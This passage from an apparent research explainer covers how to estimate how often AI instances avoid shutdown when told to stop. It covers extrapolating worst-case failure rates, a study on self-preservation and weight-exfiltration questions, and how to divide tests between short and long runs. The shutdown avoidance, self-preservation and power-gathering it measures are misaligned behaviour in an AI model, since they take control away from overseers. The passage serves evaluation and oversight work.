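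In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests 1,000 situations in which an instance receives a stop request. The probability p that the instance avoids shutdown is at least 0.1% in one situation in 100, and at least 1% in one in 1,000. As situations become 10 times rarer, −log p therefore falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this trend continues, p is 4.6% for the worst situation in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

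Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, simulating deployments of up to 90,000 inputs. The forecast for the worst input was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast from a lognormal curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

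The experiments also included multiple-choice questions about gaining power, self-preservation, and moving the model's weights or important information elsewhere. One type of question asked whether to implement changes that would temporarily shut the model down. The inputs were about 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each describing a different kind of assistant. Across all the questions, the paper's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the lognormal forecast. When no prompt in the test set had reached a 50% probability, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

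These results support the method for choices on a questionnaire, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently in open-ended situations. Estimating p is also much harder for agents. In many of their tests, they could read the probability of a specific answer directly from the model. An agent can avoid shutdown through many sequences of actions, so an evaluator has to repeat each situation many times. If p is 0.1%, there is a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 500 repetitions.

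The forecast extrapolates to more situations, but not to longer runs. It assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as deployment inputs, so testing only fresh instances can at best predict the worst case among many more fresh instances. Even if the test set includes situations from late in a run, a line fitted to the ten highest scores among 1,000 situations could miss a separate type of instance that occurs once in 10,000 starts, because those ten scores would probably all come from ordinary instances.

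### How much weight to give the longest runs

An evaluator who can copy deployed runs and try to stop the copies has to decide how many old runs to test. In the main example, only 1.5% of stop attempts come more than 100 hours into a run, but they account for 25% of all failed attempts. About 51% of attempts past 100 hours fail, compared with 2.4% of earlier ones. (The 24% above is for runs at exactly 100 hours, and the rate rises after that.)

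With a budget of 1,000 independent tests, the possible divisions compare as follows:

| Division of the tests | Tests past 100 hours | Failures expected | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deployed stop attempts | 15 | 31 | 0.52 points |
| Neyman allocation | 48 | 47 | 0.50 points |
| Half past 100 hours | 500 | 268 | 0.67 points |

Proportional sampling estimates the expected failure rate, 3.1% here, almost as precisely as Neyman allocation, and it doesn't require the evaluator to guess failure rates beforehand. If the goal is to discover how instances avoid shutdown, testing many more old runs seems worth the small loss of precision, because it produces more than eight times as many failures to study.

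Another reason to test more old runs is that their failures can do more harm. An instance that has worked for 100 hours may have collected passwords or gained control of important systems. If a failed stop at that age did 20 times as much harm as an earlier one, Neyman allocation for expected harm would put half of the tests past 100 hours. The factor of 20 is a judgement about harm, so the evaluator should publish it separately from the failure rates.

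If half of the tests were on instances that had run for more than 100 hours, about 27% of all tests would fail. To estimate the fleet's failure rate, the evaluator must weight the result for each age band by that band's share of deployed stop attempts, which gives 3.1%. Evaluators should decide how to divide the tests among age bands before testing, and publish that division with the weights and the result for each band. Otherwise, someone could present the 27% from the same 1,000 tests as the fleet's failure rate.
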